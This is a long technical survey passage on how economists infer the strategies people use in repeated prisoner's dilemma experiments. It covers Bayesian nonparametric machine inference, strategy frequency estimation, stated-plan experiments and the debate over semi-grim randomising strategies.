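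The payoffs explain part of this. Defecting once against a tit-for-tat player gains 90 points immediately, and returning to cooperation loses 90 points in the next round, which may not happen. So tit-for-tat cannot deter defection in this game at any continuation probability below 1. Grim trigger can once that probability reaches 0.75. In a game with a smaller temptation, the same mild punishments might be enough.

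### A prior over machines of any size

Engle-Warnick and colleagues recommend a limit of three or four states. Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou (2018), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games*, removed the limit with a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a prior over machines with any number of states.

Its first step can be pictured as repeatedly breaking a random part off a stick of length 1, without end. Each piece is a state, and its length is the state's popularity as a destination for transitions. On average, each break removes a fraction 1/(1 + γ) of the remaining stick, where γ is a parameter. The simulations use γ = 0.5, so the first three pieces have average lengths of 2/3, 2/9 and 2/27, leaving 1/27 for all the others. The prior therefore allows infinitely many states but makes it likely that a player uses only a few.

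A larger γ makes the pieces smaller and so favours machines with more states. At γ = 5, the first three pieces take only 42 per cent of the stick on average. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the opposite effect in one passage, but their formula agrees with Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, where the same parameter controls how many components have substantial weight.

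The second step gives every state a separate set of transition probabilities for each of the opponent's two moves, all based on the same stick. That is why the process is called hierarchical. If the player has been in a certain state n times when the opponent made a certain move, and went to state k on nₖ of those occasions, the probability of going to k next time is

(αβₖ + nₖ)/(α + n),

where βₖ is the length of piece k and α is another setting, also 0.5. If four out of four such transitions led to a state with a piece of length 2/3, the fifth will do so with probability 0.96. Familiar routes thus become more and more probable, but a new state always remains possible.

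These transitions can be random, unlike those in the 2004 method, so the model can represent semi-grim, a strategy that cooperates with high probability after cc, low probability after dd, and intermediate probability after cd or dc. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a version that always cooperates after cc, always defects after dd, and cooperates with probability 0.4 after cd or dc.

They infer the machine by Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that updates one unknown at a time. The unknowns are the player's states in each round. The program starts with a guessed state for every round, then discards the state of one round at a time and draws a replacement. A state is more likely to be drawn if the player has usually made that round's move in it and if it fits the transitions before and after. There is also some chance of creating a new state. After many passes through the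 record, the states and the transitions between them form a sample machine. In the simulations the program discarded the first 200 samples and collected 500 more, keeping every second one.

### Simulations, and the trouble with counting states

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated tit-for-tat, win-stay/lose-shift, tit-for-two-tats and semi-grim against an opponent who moved at random. They averaged 200 runs for each strategy, once with perfect records and once with noise in 20 per cent of the observations. The program needed less data to find the two-state strategies tit-for-tat and win-stay/lose-shift than to find the others. Noise made the results worse, but they still improved with more data. The program often predicted the next move well before it had found the right machine, because many machines would make the same next move.

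To decide whether a sampled machine matched a known strategy, the researchers rounded its probabilities to 0 or 1. Rounding 0.4 down to 0 and 0.6 up to 1 turns semi-grim into grim trigger, so the two strategies are indistinguishable after rounding.

As the amount of data grew, the average number of inferred states started low, rose above the true number at moderate amounts, and then fell back to it. With noise, the average stayed too high because the program added states to fit some of the errors.

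Related models have the same tendency. Fox and colleagues used a hidden Markov model with the same kind of prior to find out who speaks when in a recorded meeting. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step and determines what an observer sees. Their model created redundant states and switched rapidly among them. They point out that this may not matter for prediction, which can average over many models, but it matters when the goal is to infer the number of states. To reduce the switching, they introduced a "sticky" version of the prior, which adds weight to staying in the same state. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) still describes the original model as prone to unrealistically fast switching and presents the sticky version as a way to reduce it.

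A prior that discourages switching would not transfer easily to strategies. Against a random opponent, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift players both change state in half of all rounds, so the prior would count against them and favour grim trigger and unconditional strategies.

### Short supergames and the preference for simple machines

The human data in the 2018 paper come from the experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette in which the reward for mutual cooperation varied. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues analysed the 41 pairs whose supergames lasted at least ten rounds. When the reward was low, the most common inferred strategy was always defect. As the reward rose, always cooperate became more probable. The program found few instances of tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, but many previously unstudied machines with more than two states.

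The prior may have produced the unconditional strategies. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues concede that many pairs played cc or dd throughout and that only a few went beyond 20 rounds. When two machines fit a record equally well, their relative probabilities stay as the prior set them, so the simpler one is judged more probable. "Always cooperate" then means only that the player cooperated every time and that their response to a defection was never observed.

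The bias can persist even after a test. Suppose an opponent defects once, and the player defects once in reply and cooperates in all the other rounds. With an error probability of 0.05, this record is 19 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under always cooperate, where the defection would have to be an error. But if one-state and two-state machines get equal prior probability as groups, always cooperate starts 32 times as probable as tit-for-tat, because it is one of 2 one-state machines and tit-for-tat is one of 64 two-state machines. Always cooperate is therefore still 1.7 times as probable after the reply. After a second such reply, tit-for-tat is about 11 times as probable as always cooperate.

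Longer records therefore answer the objection, whereas a weaker preference for simplicity would let in machines that fit the noise. Each participant played many supergames, but the 2018 analysis treats every long supergame separately. Combining a person's supergames would show how that person responds to different opponents. The three Montreal students who opened with defection show why this helps. When two such players meet, both defect throughout, so a single supergame makes them look like unconditional defectors. But with about 100 choices from each of the eight students, the 2004 method gave one-state machines a probability of zero for both types.

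The many machines with more than two states are a separate problem, because a preference for simplicity should have excluded them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take one 23-round supergame as a sign that people's strategies are more complex than current theory predicts. They found some evidence of tit-for-tat and semi-grim in it, but most of the probability was on machines with three or more states. Noise could also explain this, because in their own simulations it alone pushed the inferred number of states above the true number. People make mistakes and change their minds, so at least some of the extra states probably represent lapses. The three-state machine from Montreal has better support, about 500 choices, but they come from only five people.

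A prior could also depend on more than the number of states. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a player who plays CCCC against an opponent who plays CCCD. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and grim trigger all fit the player's moves, because the record ends before the player can respond to the defection. Most people would doubt that the player always cooperates, since anyone could exploit that strategy. The researchers suggest lowering the prior probability of strategies that earn little or are not a best response.

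Later work builds richer assumptions into the inference. The program in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) infers other players' preferences and beliefs along with their strategies, and values their payoffs only to the extent that it expects them to cooperate in the same way. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model proposes short computer programs to explain an agent's behaviour, and Bayes' rule then reweights them by how well they fit the observed actions. The candidates depend on the language model's proposals, which are harder to inspect than a stick-breaking rule.

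In a study of human play, using a prior based on payoffs means assuming from the start that people avoid exploitable strategies, so the results cannot serve as independent evidence that they do.

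## Estimating the share of players who use each listed strategy

Bayesian methods infer the machines and the share of players using each one at the same time, and with short laboratory records the answer can depend heavily on the prior. Economists usually take an easier approach called strategy frequency estimation. They list a set of strategies, assume that every player follows one of them apart from occasional mistakes, and estimate only how common each strategy is. Dal Bó and Fréchette applied this method to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2011, and it has since become popular in experimental economics.

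### From choices to shares

The likelihood is a simpler version of the one that Engle-Warnick and colleagues use, because the list already supplies the machines and every strategy has the same error probability, ε:

L(π, ε) = ∏ᵢ Σₛ πₛ (1 − ε)ʰ εᵐ.

πₛ is the share of players who use strategy s. Across all supergames, s predicts h of player i's choices correctly and m incorrectly. The estimates are the shares and the error probability that maximize L.

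Suppose that the list contains only tit-for-tat and always defect, that ε is 0.1, and that three players have each played one four-round supergame.

| Player | Player's moves | Opponent's moves | Misses, tit-for-tat | Misses, always defect | Probability, tit-for-tat | Probability, always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C, D, C | C, D, C, C | 0 | 3 | 0.6561 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | D, D, D, D | C, C, D, D | 3 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.6561 |
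| 3 | C, D, D, D | D, D, D, D | 0 | 1 | 0.6561 | 0.0729 |

A computer can find the shares by alternately calculating each player's probability of using each strategy and averaging those probabilities across players. With equal starting shares, Bayes' rule gives players 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.999, 0.001 and 0.9 of playing tit-for-tat. The average, 0.633, becomes the new share of tit-for-tat. Repeating the calculation with this share gives 0.647, and the estimate then settles at 0.648. Assigning each player to the best-fitting strategy would give two thirds. The estimate is a little lower because player 3 could be a defector who made an error in round 1.

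In practice the researcher also estimates ε. Each of these three players fits one of the strategies perfectly, so the most likely value of ε is zero and the share of tit-for-tat is exactly two thirds.

Adding grim trigger to the list would not change the estimated shares, although it fits player 3 as well as tit-for-tat does. Tit-for-tat is needed to explain player 1, who cooperated after dc, and it also explains player 3. Grim trigger therefore gets a share of zero, even though nobody has seen how player 3 responds to dc. A share of zero may therefore mean only that the data can be explained without the strategy.

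### Exact matches in a trust game

Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, used an earlier method that did not include error probabilities. They studied a game in which a sender and a receiver each start a round with 40 cents. If the sender passes the money on, the receiver ends up with $1.20 and can either keep it all or return half. Fifty-six people played 20 supergames with a continuation probability of 0.8 and then 20 that lasted exactly five rounds.

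The candidates included every machine with one or two states, 12 for senders and 26 for receivers. A machine matched a supergame only if it reproduced all of the player's moves. Engle-Warnick and Slonim looked for the set of machines that together matched the most supergames, and each extra machine had to match at least another 5 per cent of the supergames. They then checked the chosen set on sessions with different people. They had tried a model with random errors, but in simulations it could not recover the strategies from supergames that averaged five rounds.

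When supergames ended at random, a single machine was enough to describe the senders' play. It sends until the receiver keeps the money and then never sends again, much like grim trigger. It matched 72 per cent of supergames in the sessions used for fitting and 67 per cent in the others. However, always sending matched 61 per cent in the fitting sessions, so the evidence for the punishment comes from a minority of supergames.

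In the five-round supergames, the share of play that the strategies matched depended heavily on which ones were listed. The 12 small machines matched 61 per cent of the senders' supergames. Adding six more, some that stop sending after a set number of rounds and others that punish for a set number, raised this to 91 per cent. Machines that stop cooperating before the known end were also among those that best described the play, and a list limited to machines with up to two states would have left them out.

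Exact matching discards a whole supergame because of one error. Strategy frequency estimation can keep that supergame because it assumes that a player uses the same strategy in every supergame, which gives it more choices to work with. For example, it treats eight five-round supergames as one record of 40 choices.

### From six strategies to twenty

Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 list had six strategies: always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay/lose-shift, and T2, which answers a defection with two defections and then returns to cooperation whatever the opponent does. They estimated the shares separately for each of the experiment's six combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Always defect and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the data.

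In those games a defection was always deliberate or the player's own mistake. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had the computer reverse each move with probability 1/8 in the main versions of their game. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their opponent's, so they could never be sure that a defection was intended. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version, and the continuation probability was 7/8. Each of the 384 participants played only one version.

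Many participants wrote that they had given an opponent the benefit of the doubt after a first defection. Among the standard strategies, only always cooperate does this. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore added "lenient" strategies that wait for a second or third defection, and strategies that open with a defection to exploit lenient opponents, bringing the list to 20. They then dropped the nine strategies whose shares were never significantly above zero and estimated the rest again from each person's last four supergames. The table gives the shares in per cent for five of the six versions.

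| Strategy | Benefit 3 | Benefit 4 | Benefit 5 | Benefit 8 | Benefit 8, no reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 14 |
| Defect after two defections in a row | 5 | 0 | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| Defect after three in a row | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Defect twice after each defection | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Defect twice after two in a row | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
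| Grim trigger | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Grim trigger after two bad rounds | 6 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds | 6 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 0 |
| Always defect | 29 | 17 | 14 | 23 | 7 |
| Tit-for-tat, opening with defection | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

A bad round is one in which either player defects, and the bad rounds have to be consecutive.

With reversals, the share of lenient strategies (counting always cooperate) was 18 per cent when the benefit was 3 and at least 60 per cent when it was higher. A benefit of 3 was too low for any equilibrium with cooperation, so players had little to gain from leniency. Win-stay, lose-shift had no share in any version, although it was an equilibrium strategy when the benefit was 8 and evolutionary theory favours it.

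The individual figures are rough. In the version with a benefit of 4, the 28 per cent share has a standard error of 8 percentage points and comes from 52 people. In simulations, the method reliably detected strategies used by at least 5 per cent of players but could miss rarer ones. Players also departed from their assigned strategy in 9 to 12 per cent of choices when the computer was reversing moves, not counting the reversals themselves, and in about 5 per cent when it was not. The 24 per cent share for always cooperate in the version without reversals probably includes people whose opponents never defected.

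Evidence that doesn't depend on a list of strategies also supports the finding that people look back further than one round. Fudenberg and colleagues regressed each choice on both players' last two moves, controlling for how cooperative the person generally was. The opponent's move two rounds earlier had a clear effect when the computer reversed moves and no significant effect when it did not.

Nay's search on the same experiment, which did not use a list of strategies, supports the same conclusion. For the three versions with reversals and a benefit of 5 or 8, it chose four states, which is the number needed to wait for three defections in a row. The methods disagree about the version with a benefit of 4, where the estimate from the list assigns 46 per cent of players to lenient forms of grim trigger, but Nay's cross-validation chose two states. The apparent mistake in the package's cross-validation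 code may explain the disagreement, since it probably favours small machines.

The entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's replication catalogue records one successful replication of the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. The entry does not name the result they tested, so it provides little evidence about the strategy shares.

### Software and unequal error rates

Writing this estimation from scratch requires programming every strategy on the list. Fabian Dvorak's stratEst, a free package for R, represents each strategy as a table with one row per state. The columns hold the probability of each move, an error probability, and the next state after cc, cd, dc and dd. The package includes the 2011 data and its six strategies, and a few commands reproduce the published shares. stratEst estimates the shares with the alternating calculation from the worked example,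 followed by a faster numerical method. It can also drop strategies that improve the fit too little to justify an extra parameter.

The package can estimate the probability of cooperating in a state, so the list can include randomising strategies such as semi-grim. It cannot estimate transitions, so the user must supply them. Nay and Gilligan's datafsm searches for the transitions but does not estimate shares.

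Even when the list of strategies is correct, some of their shares can be impossible to estimate separately, however much data there is. For example, grim trigger and always cooperate play identically when nobody ever defects. Simulating players with known shares and then estimating those shares reveals such problems.

The standard method also assumes that all players have the same error rate. Under the likelihood above, each additional round in which a player's choice differs from a strategy's prescription divides that strategy's likelihood by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 when ε is 0.05. For a player who makes errors in a fifth of rounds, the right factor is 4. A common error rate therefore gives such a player's errors too much weight as evidence about strategy. James Bland extended the method to let error rates differ between players. Fudenberg and colleagues tried a more limited version, with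 a separate error rate for each strategy, and their estimated shares hardly changed.

### Checking the estimates against stated strategies

In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) tested the method on people instead of simulated players by asking them for their strategies. Each session had three phases. The payoffs were those of their 2011 experiment, with R at 32 or 48, and the continuation probability was 1/2, 3/4 or 9/10.

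1. For 20 minutes, participants played supergames in the ordinary way.
2. For another 20 minutes they also specified a plan by answering five questions: what to do in round 1, and what to do after cc, cd, dc and dd. They still chose every move themselves. After each supergame they saw what the plan would have done, and they could revise it.
3. The computer then played 15 supergames with each person's final plan, and no one could change it.

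The participants earned money for points in every phase, so a plan that did not reflect how they wanted to play could reduce their earnings in phase 3. The table shows the final plans as percentages, with "low R" for a reward of 32 points and "high R" for 48.

| Final plan | δ = 1/2, low R | δ = 1/2, high R | δ = 3/4, low R | δ = 3/4, high R | δ = 9/10, low R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 58 | 32 | 41 | 9 | 14 |
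| Tit-for-tat | 6 | 13 | 11 | 33 | 42 |
| Grim trigger | 6 | 36 | 5 | 39 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat, opening with defection | 12 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Other | 18 | 11 | 23 | 11 | 20 |
| Participants | 50 | 56 | 44 | 46 | 50 |

Always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger made up 57 to 80 per cent of plans in every treatment. Always defect was most common where cooperation paid least. Only three of the 246 participants specified win-stay, lose-shift, which is consistent with its absence from the estimates by Fudenberg and colleagues.

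A plan made of five answers can depend only on the last round, so "grim trigger" here means cooperating in round 1 and afterwards only after cc, which is Nay and Gilligan's noisy grim. In this experiment 49 people, a fifth of the total, specified it, so a rule that best predicts pooled choices may be used by only a minority of players. In other sessions participants could also pick ready-made plans from a menu, including a true grim trigger that never returns to cooperation after a defection. Of the 126 people in those sessions with a continuation probability of 9/10 or less, 29 picked the true grim trigger and 11 built the one-round version. This is weak evidence that people prefer permanent punishment, because picking from the menu took less effort and the two versions play identically when carried out without errors.

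Dal Bó and Fréchette then estimated the shares from the choices people made themselves in phase 2 and compared these estimates with the plans. The table covers people whose plans were on the list. Each cell gives the stated share and then the estimated share, in per cent.

| Strategy | δ = 1/2, high R | δ = 3/4, low R | δ = 3/4, high R | δ = 9/10, low R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29, 27 | 59, 48 | 14, 15 | 18, 23 |
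| Tit-for-tat | 22, 13 | 12, 13 | 36, 13 | 50, 50 |
| Grim trigger | 42, 48 | 13, 10 | 41, 56 | 22, 11 |
| Tit-for-tat, opening with defection | 4, 6 | 13, 28 | none | 7, 7 |
| Always cooperate | 4, 6 | 2, 0 | 9, 17 | 2, 9 |

Most estimates are close to the stated shares, given standard errors that are often around 10 points. The one clear failure is tit-for-tat at δ = 3/4 and R = 48, where the stated share was 36 per cent and the estimate was 13 per cent. Players in this treatment cooperated in 77 per cent of rounds during phase 2, so dc, the outcome that separates tit-for-tat from grim trigger, was rare. The estimation shifted some of tit-for-tat's share to grim trigger and always cooperate, which make almost the same moves. It still correctly showed that cooperative strategies were the most common.

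Leaving out a strategy that people use distorts the estimates more. The 2011 list has no tit-for-tat that opens with defection. At δ = 1/2 and R = 32, 14 per cent of people had specified that strategy, 22 per cent had specified other plans not on the list, and 53 per cent had specified always defect. The 2011 list gave an estimate of 96 per cent for always defect. When the opening-defection strategy was added and the sample was limited to people whose plans were listed, the estimate was 76 per cent, against 73 per cent who had specified it. At δ = 3/4 and R = 32, the 2011 list gave an estimate of 74 per cent for always defect, when only 47 per cent had specified it. Some of the missing plans behave exactly like always defect if nobody makes a mistake, so part of the excess is harmless. But two people who open with defection and then play tit-for-tat also defect in every round when they meet,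 and no strategy on the list fit their play better.

Putting unnecessary strategies on the list did little harm. Nobody had specified T2, and at most 3 per cent had specified win-stay, lose-shift in any treatment. The estimates for these two strategies never exceeded 2 per cent. Including a doubtful strategy is therefore usually better than leaving it out, although a list with many near-identical strategies would divide the shares among them into small, unreliable estimates.

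### Whether committing to a plan changes play

A player who submits a binding plan can't reconsider it during play. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat with δ = 3/4 and R = 48, and one has just defected by mistake. If the other punishes, the two will alternate between the temptation payoff of 50 points and the sucker's payoff of 12, which is worth about 135 points in expectation to the punisher. Forgiving and returning to cooperation is worth 192, so a player who is free to choose would rather forgive, but one bound to tit-for-tat has to punish.

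In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by choosing a different plan at the start. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by abandoning the plan later either, even after a mistake. Binding plans need to meet only the Nash standard, so they could make empty threats look more popular than they are. In extra sessions with δ = 0.95, 53 per cent of the plans belonged to a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same plan, and 28 per cent to a subgame-perfect one.

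Phase 2 resolves much of this. Plans do not yet affect play in that phase, so people choose as freely as in an ordinary experiment, and their choices can be compared with play where nobody had a plan. Dal Bó and Fréchette included their 2011 data in such a comparison and found that asking for a plan changed overall cooperation by 3 to 4 percentage points in each of four treatments. None of these changes was significant at the 5 per cent level. Using only data from the new experiment, they estimated an increase of 3 to 10 points, significant in one of the four treatments. Asking for a plan may therefore raise cooperation slightly. The comparison cannot show whether people would have planned differently if the plan had never become binding.

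### Longer rules that a list can miss

Five questions about the last round cannot reveal longer memory, so Dal Bó and Fréchette ran sessions with a wider choice of plans, including ones that depended on several past rounds, the round number or past payoffs. At δ = 0.9, about 85 per cent of the plans chosen still depended on at most the last round or were equivalent to a plan that did. At δ = 0.95 the figure was 75 per cent, and lenient grim trigger was more popular.

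Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, gave participants more freedom by letting them build strategies from "if this, then that" rules of any length. A rule might be to cooperate after three particular outcomes in a row. If several rules fitted the history, the longest one determined the move. The payoffs were the same (R = 32), and δ was 0.95. As in the three-phase design, participants first chose directly, then wrote rules that they could overrule, and then watched the rules play for them. The analysis covers only the 82 of 116 participants who did well on a quiz about the instructions, so it may overstate how readily people in general write long rules.

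Sixty-five of the 82 players used a rule that looked back at least three rounds on at least one occasion, and rules that looked back more than one round determined about a quarter of all choices. About 60 per cent of the complete strategies did not match any of the 20 on the list by Fudenberg and colleagues, yet most of them behaved much like simple strategies. Romero and Rosokha played every strategy against the same random sequences of moves and grouped the strategies whose replies were most alike. About three quarters fell into four groups, centred on tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always defect, and tit-for-tat that opens with defection. Shares estimated from the moves alone were similar, except that grim trigger's share was 12 per cent instead of 21.

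Their design also tests the effect of commitment. In the second ten supergames, one group wrote rules while the other kept choosing directly, and the two groups cooperated in 61 and 66 per cent of rounds, a difference that chance could easily produce. People overruled their rules in only 4 per cent of choices. However, one group returned to choosing directly after 30 supergames under locked rules, and its cooperation rose from 56 to 76 per cent. Romero and Rosokha suggest that people were still learning. If so, a locked plan describes what someone wanted to do when they wrote it, which may change within a few supergames.

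Of the 82 participants, 40 at some point had a rule that defects after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation. A player can use such a rule to test whether an opponent is exploitable, which is more useful in a long supergame. The rule can also end cooperation permanently if the opponent plays grim trigger. When Romero and Rosokha simulated the participants' strategies without any rules longer than one round, cooperation in the last four rounds was 66 per cent instead of 54.

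Strategy frequency estimation almost entirely misses this behaviour. In another simulation, 82 artificial players used eight common strategies and made mistakes 5 per cent of the time. Romero and Rosokha then made a growing fraction of them defect after three rounds of mutual cooperation. As the fraction went from none to all, cooperation fell from 51 to 35 per cent. The estimated share of tit-for-tat stayed at 30 per cent, and the other shares changed by only one or two percentage points. Only the estimated error rate changed much, rising from 5 to 9 per cent, because the method treated the deliberate defections as mistakes.

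A search could find the habit, because a machine that counts three rounds of mutual cooperation and then defects needs only four states. But Nay and Gilligan's search would find it only if the habit improved predictions for all players pooled, and the search would not show how many people had it. Strategy frequency estimation provides shares with standard errors and lets a researcher test whether a strategy is more common in one treatment than another, but it cannot find a strategy that is not on the list. A researcher can combine the two methods by running the search on some of the participants, adding the resulting machine to the list, and estimating its share from the others. Using the same people for both steps would exaggerate the new strategy's share, because the search would have chosen the machine for how well it fit them.

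## Whether people follow fixed rules or randomise

Nay and Gilligan's search and the usual form of strategy frequency estimation both assume that each player follows a fixed rule and departs from it only by mistake. The results can depend heavily on that assumption. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, point to two estimates from the same treatment of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55 per cent of the players used tit-for-tat, while Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, estimated that 90 per cent used semi-grim, a type of randomising strategy.

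The treatment is probably the one with R = 48 and δ = 3/4, which had 44 participants. In an earlier version of the article, Breitmoser (2012) reports that they cooperated 94 per cent of the time after cc, 38 per cent after cd, 31 per cent after dc and 15 per cent after dd. These averages look little like tit-for-tat, which defects after cd and cooperates after dc. But averages can mislead when players differ, and most of the disagreement is about whether these averages do.

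### Semi-grim

Game theorists distinguish two ways of using chance. Someone who plays a mixed strategy picks a fixed rule at random before a supergame and sticks to it until the end. Someone who plays a behaviour strategy randomises afresh in each round. Semi-grim is a behaviour strategy with

σcc > σcd = σdc > σdd,

where σcd is the probability of cooperating after cd, and so on. Breitmoser's approximation for people is 0.9 after cc, 0.3 after cd or dc, and 0.1 after dd. The phrase "no reciprocity" in his title refers to the middle equality: the player's response does not depend on which of the two defected.

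His explanation is that people expect cooperation after cc and defection after dd, and act accordingly. After cd or dc they are unsure what the other player will do, so their choices vary. Backhaus and Breitmoser add that each choice may seem deliberate to the person who makes it, in which case randomising is only the best description available to an observer.

Semi-grim can also be an equilibrium. Suppose your opponent plays it, and let D be how much more you expect to earn from this round on if the opponent is about to cooperate than if the opponent is about to defect. You are indifferent between your two moves when the immediate gain from defecting equals the future loss:

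- if the opponent cooperates, T − R = δD(σcc − σcd);
- if the opponent defects, P − S = δD(σdc − σdd).

You lose nothing by cooperating in both cases, so D = R − S + δD(σcc − σdc), which the first condition reduces to D = T − S. Adding the two conditions then gives

σcc − σdd = (T − R + P − S) / (δ(T − S)).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1/(2δ). Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the equilibrium exists only if δ is at least 1/2. Grim trigger also becomes the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect when δ reaches 1/2. Breitmoser offers the equilibrium as an explanation of why cooperation in experiments increases around this threshold.

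The theory predicts the probabilities less well. With these payoffs, σcd should lie exactly halfway between σcc and σdd. If those are 0.9 and 0.1, σcd should be 0.5, but in practice it is about 0.3. Backhaus and Breitmoser also found the semi-grim pattern in games where no cooperative equilibrium of this kind exists.

### What a search for a fixed machine finds

If everyone plays semi-grim with Breitmoser's probabilities, a search for a deterministic machine returns noisy grim, because noisy grim predicts the more likely move after each outcome. The table compares noisy grim with tit-for-tat.

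| Last outcome | Chance of cooperating | Likelier move | Noisy grim correct | Tit-for-tat correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 0.9 | C | 90% | 90% |
| cd | 0.3 | D | 70% | 70% |
| dc | 0.3 | D | 70% | 30% |
| dd | 0.1 | D | 90% | 90% |

Extra states cannot improve on noisy grim, because nothing before the last round affects what a semi-grim player does next.

If cd and dc each make up an eighth of rounds, noisy grim is right in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 85 per cent of all rounds and tit-for-tat in 80 per cent. Nay and Gilligan measured the same five-point gap on real players, with scores of 82 and 77 per cent.

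The assumption that cd and dc each make up an eighth of rounds is reasonable. If two such players meet, exactly one defects 18 per cent of the time after a cc or dd round and 42 per cent of the time after a cd or dc round. In the long run, the share m of rounds with exactly one defection satisfies m = 0.18(1 − m) + 0.42m, so m is 0.237, or 11.8 per cent each for cd and dc. Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that cd and dc each preceded about 10 per cent of choices after the first round in 12 laboratory experiments, which would make the gap four points.

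The search therefore returns noisy grim whether people follow it with occasional slips or randomise. If everybody followed noisy grim and slipped in 15 per cent of rounds whatever the last outcome, noisy grim would again score 85 per cent, but tit-for-tat would score only 76. The observed gap is only five points because real players cooperate after dc more often than this. However, the gap would also be five points if each person always responded to dc in the same way and people who always cooperate accounted for 30 per cent of those rounds. Accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a population of randomisers from a mixture of people with different fixed rules.

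Likelihood can do more, because it takes account of how often each prediction fails. Under the assumptions above, 100 rounds of semi-grim play are typically about 14 times as likely under semi-grim as under noisy grim with a 15 per cent slip rate everywhere. But if the slip rate may differ by outcome, likelihood cannot separate the two, because noisy grim with slips in 10 per cent of rounds after cc and dd and 30 per cent after cd and dc is the same strategy as semi-grim. Whether to call the 30 per cent "mistakes" is then a matter of interpretation.

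### Twelve experiments reanalysed

Backhaus and Breitmoser used likelihood to test fixed rules on the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette had surveyed: 12 studies with 32 treatments, more than 1,900 people and almost 145,000 decisions. They tried to give fixed rules every advantage. For each treatment they considered nine lists, all of which contained always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Some added always cooperate or a tit-for-tat that opens with defection, and some let the first move be random. They combined each list with three assumptions about the players:

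- they keep one rule throughout half a session;
- they draw a new rule at random for every supergame;
- they switch between supergames with probabilities that depend on their current rule.

For each of the 32 treatments, they then kept whichever of the 27 combinations fitted best. This amounts to choosing the best of 27³², or about 10⁴⁶, possible descriptions of the whole data set.

The table compares this choice with models in which some people always defect and the others randomise. The score penalises extra parameters and poor separation between types, and lower is better. Backhaus and Breitmoser did not penalise the fixed rules for being picked after the fact.

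| Model | First halves of sessions | Second halves |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rules for each treatment | 24,919 | 22,070 |
| Always defect and two unrestricted memory-one strategies | 24,202 | 20,410 |
| Always defect and semi-grim, probabilities set in advance | 24,205 | 21,739 |
| Always defect and semi-grim, probabilities estimated for each treatment | 24,201 | 20,545 |

The third model simply uses Breitmoser's rounded cooperation probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, yet it clearly beat the best fixed rules in the first halves. Its lead in the second halves was too small to rule out chance, but it was large there too once Backhaus and Breitmoser estimated the probabilities for each treatment.

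They settled on three types of player. Defectors almost always defect. Cautious and strong cooperators play the same semi-grim strategy after the first round. In the first round, cautious cooperators cooperate 20 to 50 per cent of the time, and strong cooperators more than 90 per cent in most treatments. As the continuation probability rises relative to the threshold derived above, cautious cooperators replace defectors and then strong cooperators replace cautious ones. Backhaus and Breitmoser keep the three types in the published version (*European Economic Review*, August 2026) and stress that the game changes the shares of the types much more than it changes how they respond to earlier rounds.

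Fixed rules fit badly because the usual model allows the same error rate after every outcome. In the second halves of sessions, people cooperated 97 per cent of the time after both players had cooperated (cc) and 4 per cent after both had defected (dd), which implies a low error rate. But they cooperated 33 per cent of the time after they had cooperated and the other player had defected (cd), where always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all prescribe defection.

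A mixture of fixed rules could still produce the 33 per cent if a third of the responses came from people who always cooperate after cd. Backhaus and Breitmoser therefore looked at individuals. In the second halves, 448 people had made at least five choices after cd, and only 141 of them, or 31 per cent, departed significantly from tossing a fair coin. With five choices, someone who always means to defect but slips 5 per cent of the time would depart significantly 77 per cent of the time, while someone who cooperates at random 30 per cent of the time would do so 17 per cent of the time. The observed 31 per cent is much closer to the second figure. After dc, 55 per cent of people departed significantly from coin tossing, but defectors reach dc often, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the others respond consistently.

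Matching each person with the single strategy that fits them best leads to the same conclusion. With only fixed rules available, grim trigger fitted 22 per cent of people best and tit-for-tat 21 per cent. After Backhaus and Breitmoser added the two versions of semi-grim, those shares fell to 5 and 8 per cent, and semi-grim fitted 61 per cent of people best.

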